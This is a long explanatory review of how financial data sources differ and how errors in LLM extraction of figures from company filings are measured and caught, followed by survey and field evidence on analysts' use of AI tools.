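Du and colleagues tested accruals, the part of a company's profit that it has not yet received in cash, such as sales on credit. A well-known 1996 study found that shares in companies with high accruals later performed worse than shares in companies with low accruals. Investors have tried to profit from this pattern, which researchers call the accruals anomaly.

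One study calculated accruals twice for 19,615 company-years from 2012 to 2018, once from XBRL filings and once from Compustat. Each June it sorted companies into five groups by accruals, then measured the return from buying the lowest group and shorting the highest. The strategy earned 0.67% a month with the XBRL data and 0.30% with Compustat, and the Compustat return was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources put 32% of the observations in different groups.

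Errors in the filings do not seem to explain the gap. The results were similar when the team removed filings whose accruals tags broke the validation rules, and when it added custom tags to the calculation. Companies' later restatements may explain some of the gap. Compustat's North American file replaces a quarter's original income statement when the company restates it, according to a guide from WRDS, a data service for researchers. When the team used Compustat's unrestated annual data, the gap in monthly returns narrowed from 0.38 to 0.28 percentage points and was no longer significant at the 5% level.

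The anomaly was weak in data from FactSet, a rival vendor, so the result also depends on which vendor a researcher uses. The published version of *Lost in standardization* found that the choice between Compustat and filed data affected six of 21 such anomalies. In an older example involving industry codes, *Differences between COMPUSTAT and CRSP SIC codes and related effects on research* repeated part of an earlier study and got a significant result with Compustat's codes but not with CRSP's.

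The study is better evidence of where the sources differ than of whether the XBRL data is more accurate, because an anomaly that appears stronger in that data might really be weak or absent. Total assets were nearly the same in both sources. Differences were larger for detailed items further down the taxonomy, and for companies that were small, were growing fast or had complex accounts.

### What this does to an LLM's score

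A test that used the vendor's 1,840 as its reference value would mark a model wrong for correctly returning Hollin's reported 1,600. If the vendor had mistyped 1,840 as 1,480, an agent that copied the error from the vendor's database would get full marks. XBRL reference values can have the same effect. If a UK report gives 45 pence but the value is tagged as £45, a model that reads the report correctly fails while one that copies the tag passes.

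Errors in the reference data can make a model look less accurate than it is. Let *p* be the share of values the model extracts correctly and *q* the share of reference values that match the filing. If the two kinds of error are independent and a wrong answer never matches a wrong reference, the measured accuracy is *p* × *q*. With *q* at 95%, a perfect model scores only 95%, a model that is right 98% of the time scores 93.1%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 90.3%. The last model makes 2.5 times as many errors as the second, but its measured error rate is only 1.4 times as high (9.8% against 6.9%). About 70% of the second model's apparent errors are correct answers.

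Errors in the reference data can also create false patterns. Farr and his colleagues, who probably scored their LLM against commercial databases, found more errors at companies with complex accounting. Some of these apparent errors may result from the databases' standardisation of reported figures, because Compustat also differs most from the filings at such companies. Standardisation would not explain why the LLM did worse on larger companies, since Du and colleagues found the biggest discrepancies at smaller ones.

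Anyone who checks a sample of the model's supposed errors against the filings should also check some answers marked correct, because the score does not count mistakes that the model and the reference share. If users want the vendor's version of a figure, the prompt should include the vendor's definition. Without it, the model has no basis for excluding the cost of closing Hollin's warehouse.

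## Experiments on ways to catch extraction errors

Data extracted from thousands of new reports has no reference values, so checks must find wrong figures without knowing the right ones. Most of these checks look for contradictions within a report or between two readings of it. They miss errors that cause no contradiction, and several experiments have measured how common such errors are.

### Arithmetic checks

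Checking whether extracted figures add up to the stated totals can reveal errors even when nobody has a correct version of the dataset. In *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the 2020–21 budget of the Indian state of Karnataka, which fills seven PDF volumes and about 1,050 pages. A budget suits this method because it splits spending into several levels and gives a total at each one. Some totals also appear in two tables.

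The software made 2,311 comparisons, of which 1,952 (84%) passed. The pass rate was 80% when it added up detailed lines and compared the result with the printed total, and 96% when it compared the same total in two tables. A sum fails if any of its rows is wrong or missing, so the 84% probably understates the share of individual figures that were right.

The failures were useful because the software printed the page and row of each one. On page 3 of the first volume, for example, the original and revised budgets for 2019–20 did not add up, but the other two columns did. A reviewer could go straight to the two columns that failed.

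A failed sum check does not always mean the software misread something. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) points out that the source document may itself be inconsistent. Rounding also causes false alarms. In a table in millions, two items of $1.4 million each appear as 1 and 1, but their total appears as 3, so the check needs a small tolerance.

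Company accounts have fewer totals than a budget. The best-known rule is that assets equal liabilities plus equity. *FinRule-Bench* (2026) implements this rule as a small program that returns true or false. Suppose a company has assets of $500 million, liabilities of $300 million and equity of $200 million, up from $460 million, $280 million and $180 million a year earlier.

| What the software did | Assets | Liabilities | Equity | Balances? |
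|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything correctly | 500 | 300 | 200 | Yes |
| Got the sign of equity wrong | 500 | 300 | −200 | No |
| Took millions for thousands in every row | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Copied the previous year's column | 460 | 280 | 180 | Yes |
| Swapped liabilities and equity | 500 | 200 | 300 | Yes |

The rule catches an error in one row but misses one that affects the whole column. Comparing the figures with last year's report, which catches scale and wrong-year errors, would also expose the swap, because liabilities would seem to have fallen from 280 to 200 while assets grew.

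Panda planted 1,942 errors in real companies' accounts and found that 119 of them (6%) were impossible to detect from the statements alone.

When a sum fails a check, software can also send it back to the model for another attempt. *FinBalance* (2026) tested this on synthetic accounting records, from which models had to prepare a balance sheet. The best of six models got the whole balance sheet exactly right 46% of the time. When the researchers gave models the differences calculated by a rule-based ledger, the share of exact balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. However, smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at reporting inconsistencies in the records. This may be because the feedback pushes models to make the accounts balance instead of reporting conflicts.

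### Quotation checks

A system that requires a quotation for each value can confirm that the quoted line exists, but not that the line supports the value.

In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) measured how many wrong values pass an automated check of the quotations given to support them. The test has 1,000 questions about 90 annual and quarterly reports from 45 large US companies. Ten open models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, received three pages per question and had to return a value, its scale, its page and a verbatim quotation. A program then checked whether the quotation was on that page and contained the value.

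When the answer was on the pages, 5,293 correct answers and 944 wrong ones passed every check, so about 15% of the accepted values were wrong. The share was about 5% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and 23% for Microsoft's Phi-4. The models also returned 73 values that passed the checks when the figure was not on the pages.

Of the 944 wrong answers, 57% had the right digits with the wrong scale or unit, and 30% came from the wrong column of the right line. In one case, Qwen3.5-9B was asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the first nine months of 2025. It quoted the correct line, which contains four numbers, but returned −2,874 instead of 3,145.

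Nandula suggests that models should also have to quote the column heading and the statement of units. That would target 87% of the errors that passed. However, 30 of the questions used a page with no statement of units, so the software would sometimes have to look for one elsewhere in the report.

Telling a model that its answer had failed a check, and asking again, raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. Phi-4 gained 31 correct answers but also 16 new wrong ones that passed, because a model can satisfy the check by finding a line that contains its wrong number. Letting models reason at length before answering worked better. Fewer wrong answers passed for all five ranked models with a reasoning mode, and for gpt-oss-20b the number fell from 112 to 56. However, the models generated 8 to 67 times as much text.

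Larger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the check would be just as blind to the ones they did make.

An overly strict check rejects good quotations. Gun reports that in a separate study of ten models, only 50.6% of quotations from MD&A matched the filing exactly, but 95.6% matched when the check ignored differences in spacing, typography and capitalization.

Gun and a co-author, Liang, also tested automatic repair of failed quotations, with a safeguard that blocks a replacement if it would change the sign of a number or drop a word such as "not". The software replaced 805 quotations with text from the filings, and two outside readers each judged the same random sample of 100 replacements. They agreed that 74 kept the original meaning, 7 changed it and 2 were unclear, and they disagreed about the other 17. Between 7% and 26% of the sampled repairs therefore changed the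 meaning, depending on how the unclear and disputed cases are counted.

Two LLMs judged the same 100 items and agreed on 86, but on six of those both readers had chosen a different verdict from the LLMs. A system that repairs quotations should keep the model's original wording beside the replacement so that a reviewer can compare them.

### Agreement between models

Another approach is to run several models on the same report, accept the values they agree on and have a person check the rest. This works well if the models make different mistakes. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, tested what happens when they make the same mistakes.

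Gun wanted to know how many companies disclose a numerical limit in a loan covenant, such as a rule that debt can't exceed four times earnings. Gun used keyword rules to find relevant passages in the 15,600 10-Ks from an earlier study of economic shocks, then gave the same passages and instructions to each of the four open models from that study.

Some companies attach their loan agreements to the 10-K as exhibits. When Gun counted only the body of the 10-K, each model found a limit in 20% to 22% of filings. Including the exhibits raised each model's rate by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points. But each pair of models disagreed on 5% to 6% of filings, and including the exhibits changed that share by at most 0.30 points. In 310 filings, all four models switched from "no" to "yes".

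Including the exhibits also changed a historical trend. Between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025, the share of filings with a limit rose by about 13 percentage points without the exhibits and by less than 8 with them. The models agreed about the trend in both cases, so their agreement could not show which version was right.

Shared errors disappear from such comparisons because of simple arithmetic. Each model's answer can be written as

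answer = correct value + shared error + the model's own error.

Subtracting one model's answer from another's cancels the correct value and the shared error, leaving only the difference between the models' own errors. Suppose a faulty page search gives two models only Brackwater's 2024 income statement. Both return net sales of 45,900 for 2025, when the correct figure is 48,250. The shared error is −2,350, but the difference between the answers is zero. If one model also misreads a digit and returns 45,600, the difference of 300 reflects only the misread digit, not the wrong year. Likewise, a shared mistake on a yes-or-no question flips both answers, so they still match.

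The only way to find errors that all the models share is to go back to the reports. Gun had two frontier LLMs, from Anthropic and OpenAI, read a sample of 420 filings in full, with their debt exhibits, and then settled the cases where the two disagreed. When all four original models had found a limit, the LLM readers confirmed it in 138 of 140 filings. When all four had found none, an estimated 5% of filings did state one (95% interval 2.5% to 9.2%). All four models missed the limit in about one in eight of the filings that stated one, so no model's recall could exceed about 88%.

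A review process that looked only at disagreements would accept 89% of filings unseen, including all of these omissions.

Gun traced each of the 16 missed limits in the sample to a rule that all four models shared:

- In eight, the limit was of a kind that Gun wanted to count but the instructions did not ask for, such as a cap on dividends tied to a financial measure.
- In five, the keyword rules had not selected the passage.
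- In two, the limit was a formula, and the software counted only plain numbers.
- In one, all four models found the limit, but the sentence ran across a page break. The quotation check rejected it because the models had left out the page number and the running header.

The 5% falls to about 1% if only ordinary covenants that the borrower must meet at regular dates are counted. The readers were also LLMs, so they may have missed some limits too. Gun labelled 30 settled clauses without seeing the readers' verdicts, and agreed with them on 24, disagreed on two and was undecided on four.

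Instructions can also lead different models to make the same mistake. Gun's software ignored limits that a model had labelled as something other than a loan condition, such as a bank's regulatory capital requirement. In 56 filings, this rule removed the only limit that each of the four models had found, but the readers found a loan covenant in all 56 filings. The instructions listed capital, leverage and liquidity requirements as examples of regulatory capital, although loan covenants also use these measures.

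Models from different developers make similar mistakes even apart from such rules. Gun put a broader question about covenants to 12 other models from nine developers and compared their answers on 500 documents with a frontier model's, which served as the reference. If two models each differ from the reference on 10% of documents and their errors are independent, both should differ on 1%. In the typical pair, both models differed on about 5.5 times as many documents as independence would predict. Hard documents and mistakes by the reference model may explain part of this, though correcting the seven reference errors that Gun found hardly changed the result.

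Agreement between models is still useful if users treat "yes" and "no" differently. In Gun's data, a unanimous "yes" was almost always right, and the readers found a limit in 48 of 60 filings where the models disagreed. Reviewers should therefore check the filings where models disagree and a random sample of those where every model answered "no".

### Models as reviewers

A different model can also check the extracted data for errors. Most evidence on how well this works comes from tests in which the model looks for errors in the documents themselves, which is harder than comparing one value with one page.

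He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, built a test called FinED-Bench from 973 Chinese financial documents published in 2025. The documents include research reports, contracts and prospectuses, but not balance sheets or income statements. GPT-4o inserted 4,123 errors of 15 types, and five finance experts checked them. Some errors were simple, such as a date of 30 February, while others required comparing parts of a document, such as text that reports growth of 10.9% above a table that shows 5.7%. A model scored a point only if it identified the sentence containing the error and named the type of error.

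GPT-4o did best of the models tested, with an F1 score of 48%. Its recall was 67% and its precision 38%, so in a document with four errors it would find just under three and raise between four and five false alarms. Some of the false alarms were real errors that it had put in the wrong category. On errors that require reasoning across the document, its F1 score fell to 38%. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it also wrote the errors and helped filter them.

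The task was much harder with longer documents. The highest F1 score any model reached was 60% on industry research reports, which are short, and under 10% on bond prospectuses. A 10-K is closer in length to a prospectus, so a system should give a reviewing model only the relevant pages.

Results also depended on whether the researchers asked about all types of error at once or one type at a time. Across five configurations of small open models given the whole document, asking about one type at a time raised average recall from 28% to 37% but cut precision from 37% to 16%. A model asked to look for one kind of error may tend to report it even when it isn't there.

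These models are now old. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 53% on a separate set of 56 English documents, with a recall of 50%. Current models probably do better.

*FinAuditing* tested 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 1,102 cases based on mistakes that the Data Quality Committee's rules had found in 218 real US filings. Models scored higher when the question pointed more precisely to the problem. GPT-4o was right 91.8% of the time when it was given two concepts and had to say which of three kinds of mistake linked them. When models had to search part of a filing for wrongly tagged concepts, the best one included a correct answer among its first 20 guesses in only 12.4% of cases.

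When models had to recalculate a reported value from the filing's own rules, the best one got 13.9% right. Most models could usually find the reported value but failed on the calculation. The test limited each answer to 512 tokens, which left little room for a long sum, so this score may understate their ability.

*FinAuditing* takes its cases from the output of ordinary code, so code had already found every error in it. Code is therefore better for checks that someone can write as a rule. An LLM is more useful for narrow questions that need judgement, such as whether the caption beside a number refers to net sales or total revenue.

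### Confidence scores

A system can attach a confidence score to each extracted value and send low-scoring values to a person to check. The score may come from the probabilities the model assigned to its output tokens, from a confidence rating that the model generates, or from how often the model gives the same answer over several runs.

AUROC is a common measure of how well a score separates correct values from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores give 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) tested token probabilities on invoices, where frontier LLMs got 26% of fields wrong, and found an AUROC of 0.705. Token probabilities measure the model's confidence in the text it is writing, so if the recognition software has already misread a 3 as an 8, the model can copy the 8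 with high probability.

Stated confidence did better in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026), which used Claude Sonnet 5. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.845 on a difficult set where only 49% of values were right. In the same set, values that the software could locate in the document were right about 35 percentage points more often than those it could not. The quotation check is therefore a useful signal, but it cannot prove that a value is correct.

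A score is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the values with a score of 0.9 are right. A score can rank values well without being calibrated, so a good ranking alone does not show where to put the cut-off for accepting them. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) describes a method in which the user first decides what share of the accepted values may be wrong. The software then tests cut-offs on documents with known answers and chooses one that keeps errors within that limit, with a margin for chance. A person checks the values below the cut-off.

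The more known answers a test includes, the smaller the margin it needs for chance. If the system accepts 300 values and all of them are right, the user can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. If it accepts only 50 values and all of them are right, the user can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 6%.

The accuracy measured for a confidence cut-off applies only to documents like the ones used to set it. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) gives a rare account of cut-offs in a working system. A cut-off that reached 99% accuracy on the first set of pages passed 70% of the pages in a later test, with 98.7% accuracy. A stricter cut-off of 0.99 for every field passed 2,702 pages, of which 19 were wrong, and sent 97.2% of the wrong pages to full review.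 For landowners' details, however, 0.6% of pages met that standard, so staff had to check nearly every record.

Some systems filter extractions by score without first measuring the error rate that the cutoff implies. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes a prototype for insurance claims that filters out extractions scoring below a default of 0.7. The paper recommends regular audits against experts' answers, which are needed to learn that error rate.

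Confidence scores may work less well on annual reports than on invoices or land records. A model that misreads thousands as millions can still give every digit a high confidence score, and running it several times would not expose the error if, like Nemotron, it made the same mistake each time.

### Human review

Rules may require firms and auditors to review data, but someone has to choose which values to check. Review by exception covers only the values that failed a test or had a low score, while review by sampling covers a random selection, including values that passed.

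Suppose a dataset has 30,000 values, of which 300 are wrong. Automatic checks flag 600 values for review, including 200 of the wrong ones. If reviewers recognise 60% of the flagged errors, they correct 120. The dataset still has 180 errors, of which reviewers missed 80 and the checks never flagged 100. Better checks would reduce the number of unflagged errors but not the number that reviewers miss, which only better reviewing would reduce.

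Checking a random sample of the 29,400 values that passed would correct very few of the remaining errors, but it would help estimate how many there are. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 100 of those values were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain one error on average, and about 36% of such samples would contain none. A team that found no errors in its sample could rule out an error rate of 1% but could not conclude that the data was free of errors.

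Sampling works better if it covers each field and type of company separately, because errors cluster in some of them. A sample spread evenly over all 30 fields would include only about ten values for short-term debt.

Reviewers may catch fewer than the assumed 60% of errors. The closest evidence comes from He and colleagues, who asked two second-year finance students to find the errors in 100 of the study's documents. The students caught 61% of the simple errors, 45% of those that required financial knowledge and 44% of those that required reasoning across the document. When they reported an error, they were right more than 80% of the time. Their overall F1 score was 64%, compared with 48% for GPT-4o on the full set.

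Professional analysts would probably do better than two students, and checking one extracted value against its page is easier than searching a long document for unknown errors. But a wrong value from an extraction system often comes from a real line of the right table, as in the Bank of America example, and a reviewer who sees only that line may accept it. A stronger test of human review would be to plant such values in a dataset and count how many analysts with access to the filings noticed them.

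Until someone runs that test, firms can measure how many errors their own reviewers catch by mixing known errors into the queue. They can also make errors easier to see by showing the table's title, units and column headings next to the highlighted number on the review screen. For important figures, reviewers could read the value from the page and type it in before they see what the system extracted, so that a plausible wrong number cannot influence their reading.

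## Field studies and surveys of analysts

Analysts who use extracted figures have to check them alongside their other work. Sell-side analysts work for brokers and investment banks and publish research on companies, usually with an earnings forecast. Buy-side analysts work for funds that invest money. Researchers have surveyed both groups about AI and compared sell-side analysts' forecasts before and after new tools became available.

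### How many use AI, and for what

In *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry*, Christ, Kim and Yip (2025) report a survey of 190 sell-side analysts at 140 firms. About 58% used AI at least "a little". The average answer was 1.77 on a scale from 1 ("none at all") to 5 ("a great deal"), which implies an average of about 2.3 among users. Fifty-six analysts said they used it to summarise text, 37 to collect text, image or audio data, and only 11 to develop a forecasting model. In interviews, some analysts described collecting non-standard performance measures from filings and call transcripts. XBRL often does not help with these, because companies tend to report them in untagged parts of a filing.

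A working paper on this survey dates from 2024, so use among sell-side analysts is probably higher now. In a newer survey of institutional investors, such as pension and investment funds, 68% reported extensive or moderate use of AI in research, but only 41% regularly used it on filings such as 10-Ks (Center for Audit Quality, *How Investors are Using AI in the Decision-Making Process*, 2026). The survey, conducted in May 2026, had 100 respondents, each with at least $500 million under management (*How Investors Are Using AI to Review Your Disclosures*, 2026). With a sample that small, the 41% could easily be off by ten percentage points.

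Morrison (2026), in *Institutional Investors' Use of AI Is Accelerating*, notes that investors who use AI on filings mostly ask it to summarise MD&A and risk factors and to extract financial or operational metrics. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, likewise lists summarising and extracting information as the top use of AI among its members.

Investors use AI even more for earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. Axios' *How institutional investors are using AI in investment research* (2026) covers a survey by the consultancy Brunswick in which 46% of institutional investors said they were more likely to skip a call and read an AI summary instead. These investors may miss caveats that the summary leaves out.

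Private investors use AI less often. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant surveyed 2,175 of them for *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (2024). Of those who had used AI, 41% used it rarely and 32% at least weekly. They most often asked it to interpret financial data or define terms. People with more financial education were more likely to use it for calculations and comparisons between companies. The researchers recruited through an online survey site and a brokerage app, so the sample probably overstates use among all private investors.

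The table also includes a survey by Hebbia, which sells AI software to financial firms. CFOtech UK's *Survey finds AI core to Wall Street research workflows* (2026) reports the results.

| Respondents | Use of AI | Trust or concern |
|---|---|---|
| 190 sell-side analysts | 58% at least "a little" | 55% concerned about accuracy or bias |
| 100 institutional investors (audit-quality survey) | 68% extensive or moderate | 33% mostly or completely trust the output |
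| Institutional investors (Brunswick) | 54% call AI output an important part of research | About 40% trust AI summaries as much as sell-side ones |
| 529 finance professionals (Hebbia) | 93% use or are evaluating it | Concerns about verification |
| 2,175 private investors | 47% have used it | 54% concerned about reliability and accuracy |

The rows are not comparable because each survey asked a different question. Hebbia's 93% combines people who use AI with people who are only considering it, and 25% of its respondents called AI fully integrated at their firm or team. The sponsors also have a stake in the results, since Hebbia benefits if AI looks standard and the Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors, benefits if investors want independent checks.

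The last column also measures opinion, not error rates. An investor who does not notice a wrong figure will not count it as a reason for distrust. Some of Christ and colleagues' interviewees had seen tools summarise information incorrectly. In a survey covered by FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*, more than one in four executives reported AI errors in material that reached outsiders or company boards. Neither survey gives the number of correct outputs, so an error rate cannot be calculated from either.

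### AI tools inside the data platforms

Many analysts get AI tools through a data platform that their firm already pays for. Xue, Zhang and Zhu list the main launches in *Generative AI for Analysts*. FactSet announced its assistant, Mercury, on 14 December 2023. Mercury answers questions in ordinary language from FactSet's databases, draws charts and fills in presentation templates. Bloomberg added AI summaries of earnings calls in January 2024, a tool for questions across more than 200 million company documents in April 2025, and a conversational assistant, ASKB, in February 2026. S&P Global's Capital IQ platform launched ChatIQ for questions about financial documents in November 2024, and since October 2025 a later version has been able to read several documents at once. AlphaSense sells a similar search service for filings, call transcripts and brokers' research.

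Mercury therefore looks figures up in a database, while the tools that search documents have to find the right page and read it.

Some brokers have built their own assistants, such as Morgan Stanley's AskResearchGPT. Another firm, which Christ and colleagues interviewed, loaded all its past research reports into an AI system so that analysts could answer clients' questions faster.

### Reports before and after FactSet's assistant

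Xue and colleagues used Mercury's launch to estimate how an AI assistant affects analysts' work. They collected 162,862 reports on US companies from January 2022 to October 2024 and kept those with a new earnings forecast that they could match to a forecast database. The September 2026 version of the study covers 46,853 report-company pairs from 413 analyst teams at 21 brokers. They used GPT-4o-mini to count the sources, topics and methods in each report. Two students checked a sample and found that about 3% of the sources and 11% of the topics were wrong or missing.

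The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which tries to separate the effect of an event from changes that would have happened anyway. Here the researchers compared reports that cited FactSet as a source with reports that did not:

effect = (change in FactSet reports) − (change in other reports).

Reports that cited FactSet used about 19 sources before the launch and 24 after it, while the number in other reports stayed roughly flat. If the other reports had gained half a source, the estimated effect would be 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 sources. The researchers also adjusted for the date, the analyst, the company in that year and the broker in that year, so that a shift towards larger companies, for example, would not look like an effect of AI.

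The design assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the launch. Xue and colleagues tested this quarter by quarter for report content, and the two groups mostly moved together during 2023. That test does not cover forecast accuracy, the result that matters most here.

After the launch, reports that cited FactSet gained about 26% more sources, 24% more topics and 21% more methods of analysis, relative to pre-launch averages. They were also 3.3 percentage points more likely to come out within three days of a company's results, compared with an average of 29%. But this gain in speed disappeared when the researchers adjusted for each company, analyst and broker month by month instead of year by year.

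The fall in accuracy held up better. The study scores each forecast against other analysts' recent forecasts for the same company:

score = (median error of forecasts in the past 90 days − the analyst's own error) / standard deviation of those errors.

Suppose other analysts' forecasts for Hollin Pumps missed its earnings by a median of 10 cents a share, with a standard deviation of 5 cents. An analyst who missed by 8 cents would score 0.4. The estimated effect after the launch was −0.157, which would increase that miss to about 8.8 cents. The average score in the sample was 0.435, so the drop is roughly a third of the usual lead over earlier forecasts. The result was similar with the month-by-month adjustment (−0.184), but weaker when the researchers compared only reports by the same analyst on the same company (−0.097, significant only at the 10% level).

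An earlier draft, from November 2025, gave larger effects, and some articles may still quote them.

| | November 2025 draft | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 52,428 reports | 46,853 report-company pairs |
| More sources | 40% | 26% |
| More topics | 34% | 24% |
| More methods | 25% | 21% |
| Forecasts | Errors 59% higher (about $0.44 a share) | Relative accuracy 0.157 standard deviations lower |

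The last row uses different scales, but the new version also reports a measure that is easier to compare with the draft's 59%. It divides each forecast error by the average error of recent forecasts for the same company, and errors rose by about 6% of that average. The draft matched similar reports and made broader adjustments, for example by industry, so some of its 59% probably came from differences between the analysts and companies in the two groups.

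### Heavy workloads and conflicting information

Accuracy fell mostly among analysts who had more work or less help. The table splits the analysts in three ways and gives the estimated change in accuracy score for each half.

| Split | Heavier workload | Lighter workload |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered (above or below the median) | −0.174 | +0.044 |
| Team size (small or large) | −0.191 | −0.020 |
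| Forecasts revised that day (two or more companies, or one) | −0.205 | −0.066 |

None of the changes in the lighter column was statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap between the columns was significant at the 5% level only for the number of companies covered, even though the researchers used one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach. The pattern is consistent across three measures, but no single comparison is strong.

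Xue and colleagues think the assistant gives busy analysts more material than they can check and combine. In support, they found that positive and negative signals about earnings were more mixed in FactSet reports after the launch, and that reports with more mixed signals had less accurate forecasts.

They then gave similar information to a random forest, a statistical model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were counts of positive and negative signals from each report, the company's past financial data and other analysts' average forecasts. The researchers trained the model on 70% of the data, used it to predict earnings for the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. The analysts' accuracy score fell by 0.100 after the launch, while the model's showed no detectable change (+0.018). The model had an unfair advantage because its training data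 included years after some of the earnings it was predicting.

### Citations in place of usage records

The study's main limitation is that it measures citations of FactSet rather than use of Mercury. The researchers' software searched each report for lines containing both "source" and "FactSet", so it counted a chart labelled "Source: FactSet" whether the analyst had asked Mercury for it, downloaded a spreadsheet or reused last quarter's template. An analyst who wrote a report with ChatGPT and cited only Bloomberg would fall in the comparison group.

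Some evidence links the citations to AI. FactSet reports showed more signs of AI writing after the launch on two of three measures, though both results were significant only at the 10% level. Xue and colleagues also interviewed a junior analyst who uses FactSet's AI every day. Other evidence counts against the link. FactSet's preview programme for AI products had only a little over 50 clients at the end of its 2024 financial year, two months before the sample ends. Yet the number of sources jumped in the first quarter of 2024 and then changed little until the last quarter, whereas a tool that spread gradually would more naturally produce a gradual rise.

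Analysts also chose whether to cite FactSet. The share of reports that did so rose from about 25% to about 50% after the launch, so the group changed. When the researchers dropped analysts who switched and compared the rest, accuracy still fell, by 0.100. A similar test on reports that cited Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ found no change. This makes a general trend less likely, although Bloomberg had AI summaries of earnings calls for most of the later period.

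The sample is also narrow, since JPMorgan and Wells Fargo wrote about 60% of the reports. In the earlier draft, the results held when the researchers left out each broker in turn. The estimates are best read as changes in FactSet users' reports after the launch, with Mercury as one plausible cause.

### Brokers that invest in AI

Studies that compare brokers find the opposite effect on accuracy. In *AI-powered Analysts*, Kimbrough, Subasi and Yang found that analysts at brokers with greater AI integration made more accurate earnings forecasts. The gain was larger for analysts who had less experience with a company and for companies with more readable reports. The researchers attribute much of the gain to AI reducing optimism and decision fatigue, the decline in judgement that comes from making many forecasts in a row.

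Shanthikumar and Yoo, in *Beyond Automation*, also found better forecasts at banks that invested in AI, and their results bear more directly on extraction. Analysts at those banks issued forecasts sooner after a 10-K, particularly once the company had moved to Inline XBRL, which is easier for software to read. They also covered more companies and took part in more earnings calls. Shanthikumar and Yoo interpret this as analysts spending the time they save on information that is not in the filings. They found consistent results when they examined the launch of Morgan Stanley's AskResearchGPT.

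Christ and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of that study, brokers with one standard deviation more AI investment forecast share prices about 2.3% more accurately. That version measured investment by brokers' hiring of AI specialists, from 2010 to 2019 according to Xue and colleagues, so most of its evidence comes from older forms of machine learning.

Comparisons between brokers can mislead because a bank that hires AI specialists may also have better analysts, more data and closer contact with company managers, and researchers cannot adjust for every such difference. The same caution applies to *Generative AI and Asset Management*, which reports that hedge funds that rely more on generative AI earn higher returns, and links this partly to the funds' AI talent.

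Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which lasted about a month in 2023, gives cleaner evidence that AI can help. Christ and colleagues cite a study which found that Italian analysts who had used ChatGPT made less accurate forecasts during the ban. The ban covered the whole country at once, so analysts did not choose whether to lose the tool.

### AI-written articles on Seeking Alpha

Bradshaw, Ma, Yost and Zou studied Seeking Alpha, a website where investors, most of them not professional analysts, publish research on shares. According to a summary of their results in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem*, AI-detection software classed about 1.6% of articles as AI-assisted around the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 and 13.5% at the peak. The proportion fell sharply after the site banned AI writing in 2023.

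Investors reacted less to an AI-assisted article than to a human-written one. Trading volume in a share was 15.6% higher in the ten minutes after a human-written article than in the ten minutes before, but only 8.0% higher after an AI-assisted one. Readers also commented less on AI-assisted articles. AI-assisted articles by contributors with at least 18 months on the site moved the market more than those by people who joined just after ChatGPT appeared.

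The total effect looked better, because authors who adopted AI published 33.1% more articles and wrote about smaller companies that others had ignored. The proportion of companies with coverage rose from about 40% to 47%, and shares became easier to trade. An investor in a small company might therefore gain from an average AI-assisted article if there would otherwise be none. But the researchers measured how investors reacted, and investors can react to an article without knowing that a figure in it is wrong.

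### How both findings can hold

AI can help analysts with some tasks and slow them down on others. During the Italian ban, analysts lost a general assistant that saved time on routine work. Mercury retrieves more information, which someone then has to read. For an analyst who covers 30 companies, a tool that correctly fills last quarter's figures into a spreadsheet saves time, but one that returns 24 sources to weigh instead of 19 adds work.

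How much analysts use AI may also matter. The abstract of *Too Much of a Good Thing* describes an inverted U, in which moderate use improves forecast accuracy and excessive reliance weakens the gain. If so, brokers could benefit on average while their heaviest users do badly.

The studies also use different comparison groups to measure accuracy. Xue and colleagues score each analyst against other recent forecasts for the same company, many of which may also come from analysts with AI tools. If everyone's forecasts improved but FactSet users' improved least, their relative scores would fall even though their errors shrank.

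The findings on workload are harder to reconcile. Kimbrough and colleagues found that AI reduces decision fatigue, while Xue and colleagues found the largest loss of accuracy on days when analysts revised several forecasts. Both could be right if the brokers' tools removed work and FactSet's added it, but neither group observed which tasks analysts gave to AI. Usage records showing what each analyst asked for, and when, would settle the disagreement.

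### Forecast errors and extraction errors

None of these studies measures extraction errors directly by comparing the figures an AI tool gave analysts with those in the filings. They measure the quality of the analyst's final forecast, as do comparisons with a model's own forecasts, such as *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (2024).

Forecast accuracy is a poor test of extraction because a wrong input can improve a forecast by luck. Suppose Hollin earned $0.42 a share in 2025 and an analyst expects 10% growth, which gives a forecast of $0.46. If a tool returns $0.40 by mistake, the forecast becomes $0.44. The mistake raises the forecast error from 4 cents to 6 if Hollin then earns $0.50, but cuts it from 3 cents to 1 if Hollin earns $0.43.

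The results from Xue and colleagues do not rule out extraction errors as a cause. They tested for invented or irrelevant content by checking whether the signals in FactSet reports still predicted whether earnings would rise or fall, and found no clear change. But a wrong figure can still point in the right direction, as when a sales figure that is 10% too high correctly shows growth.

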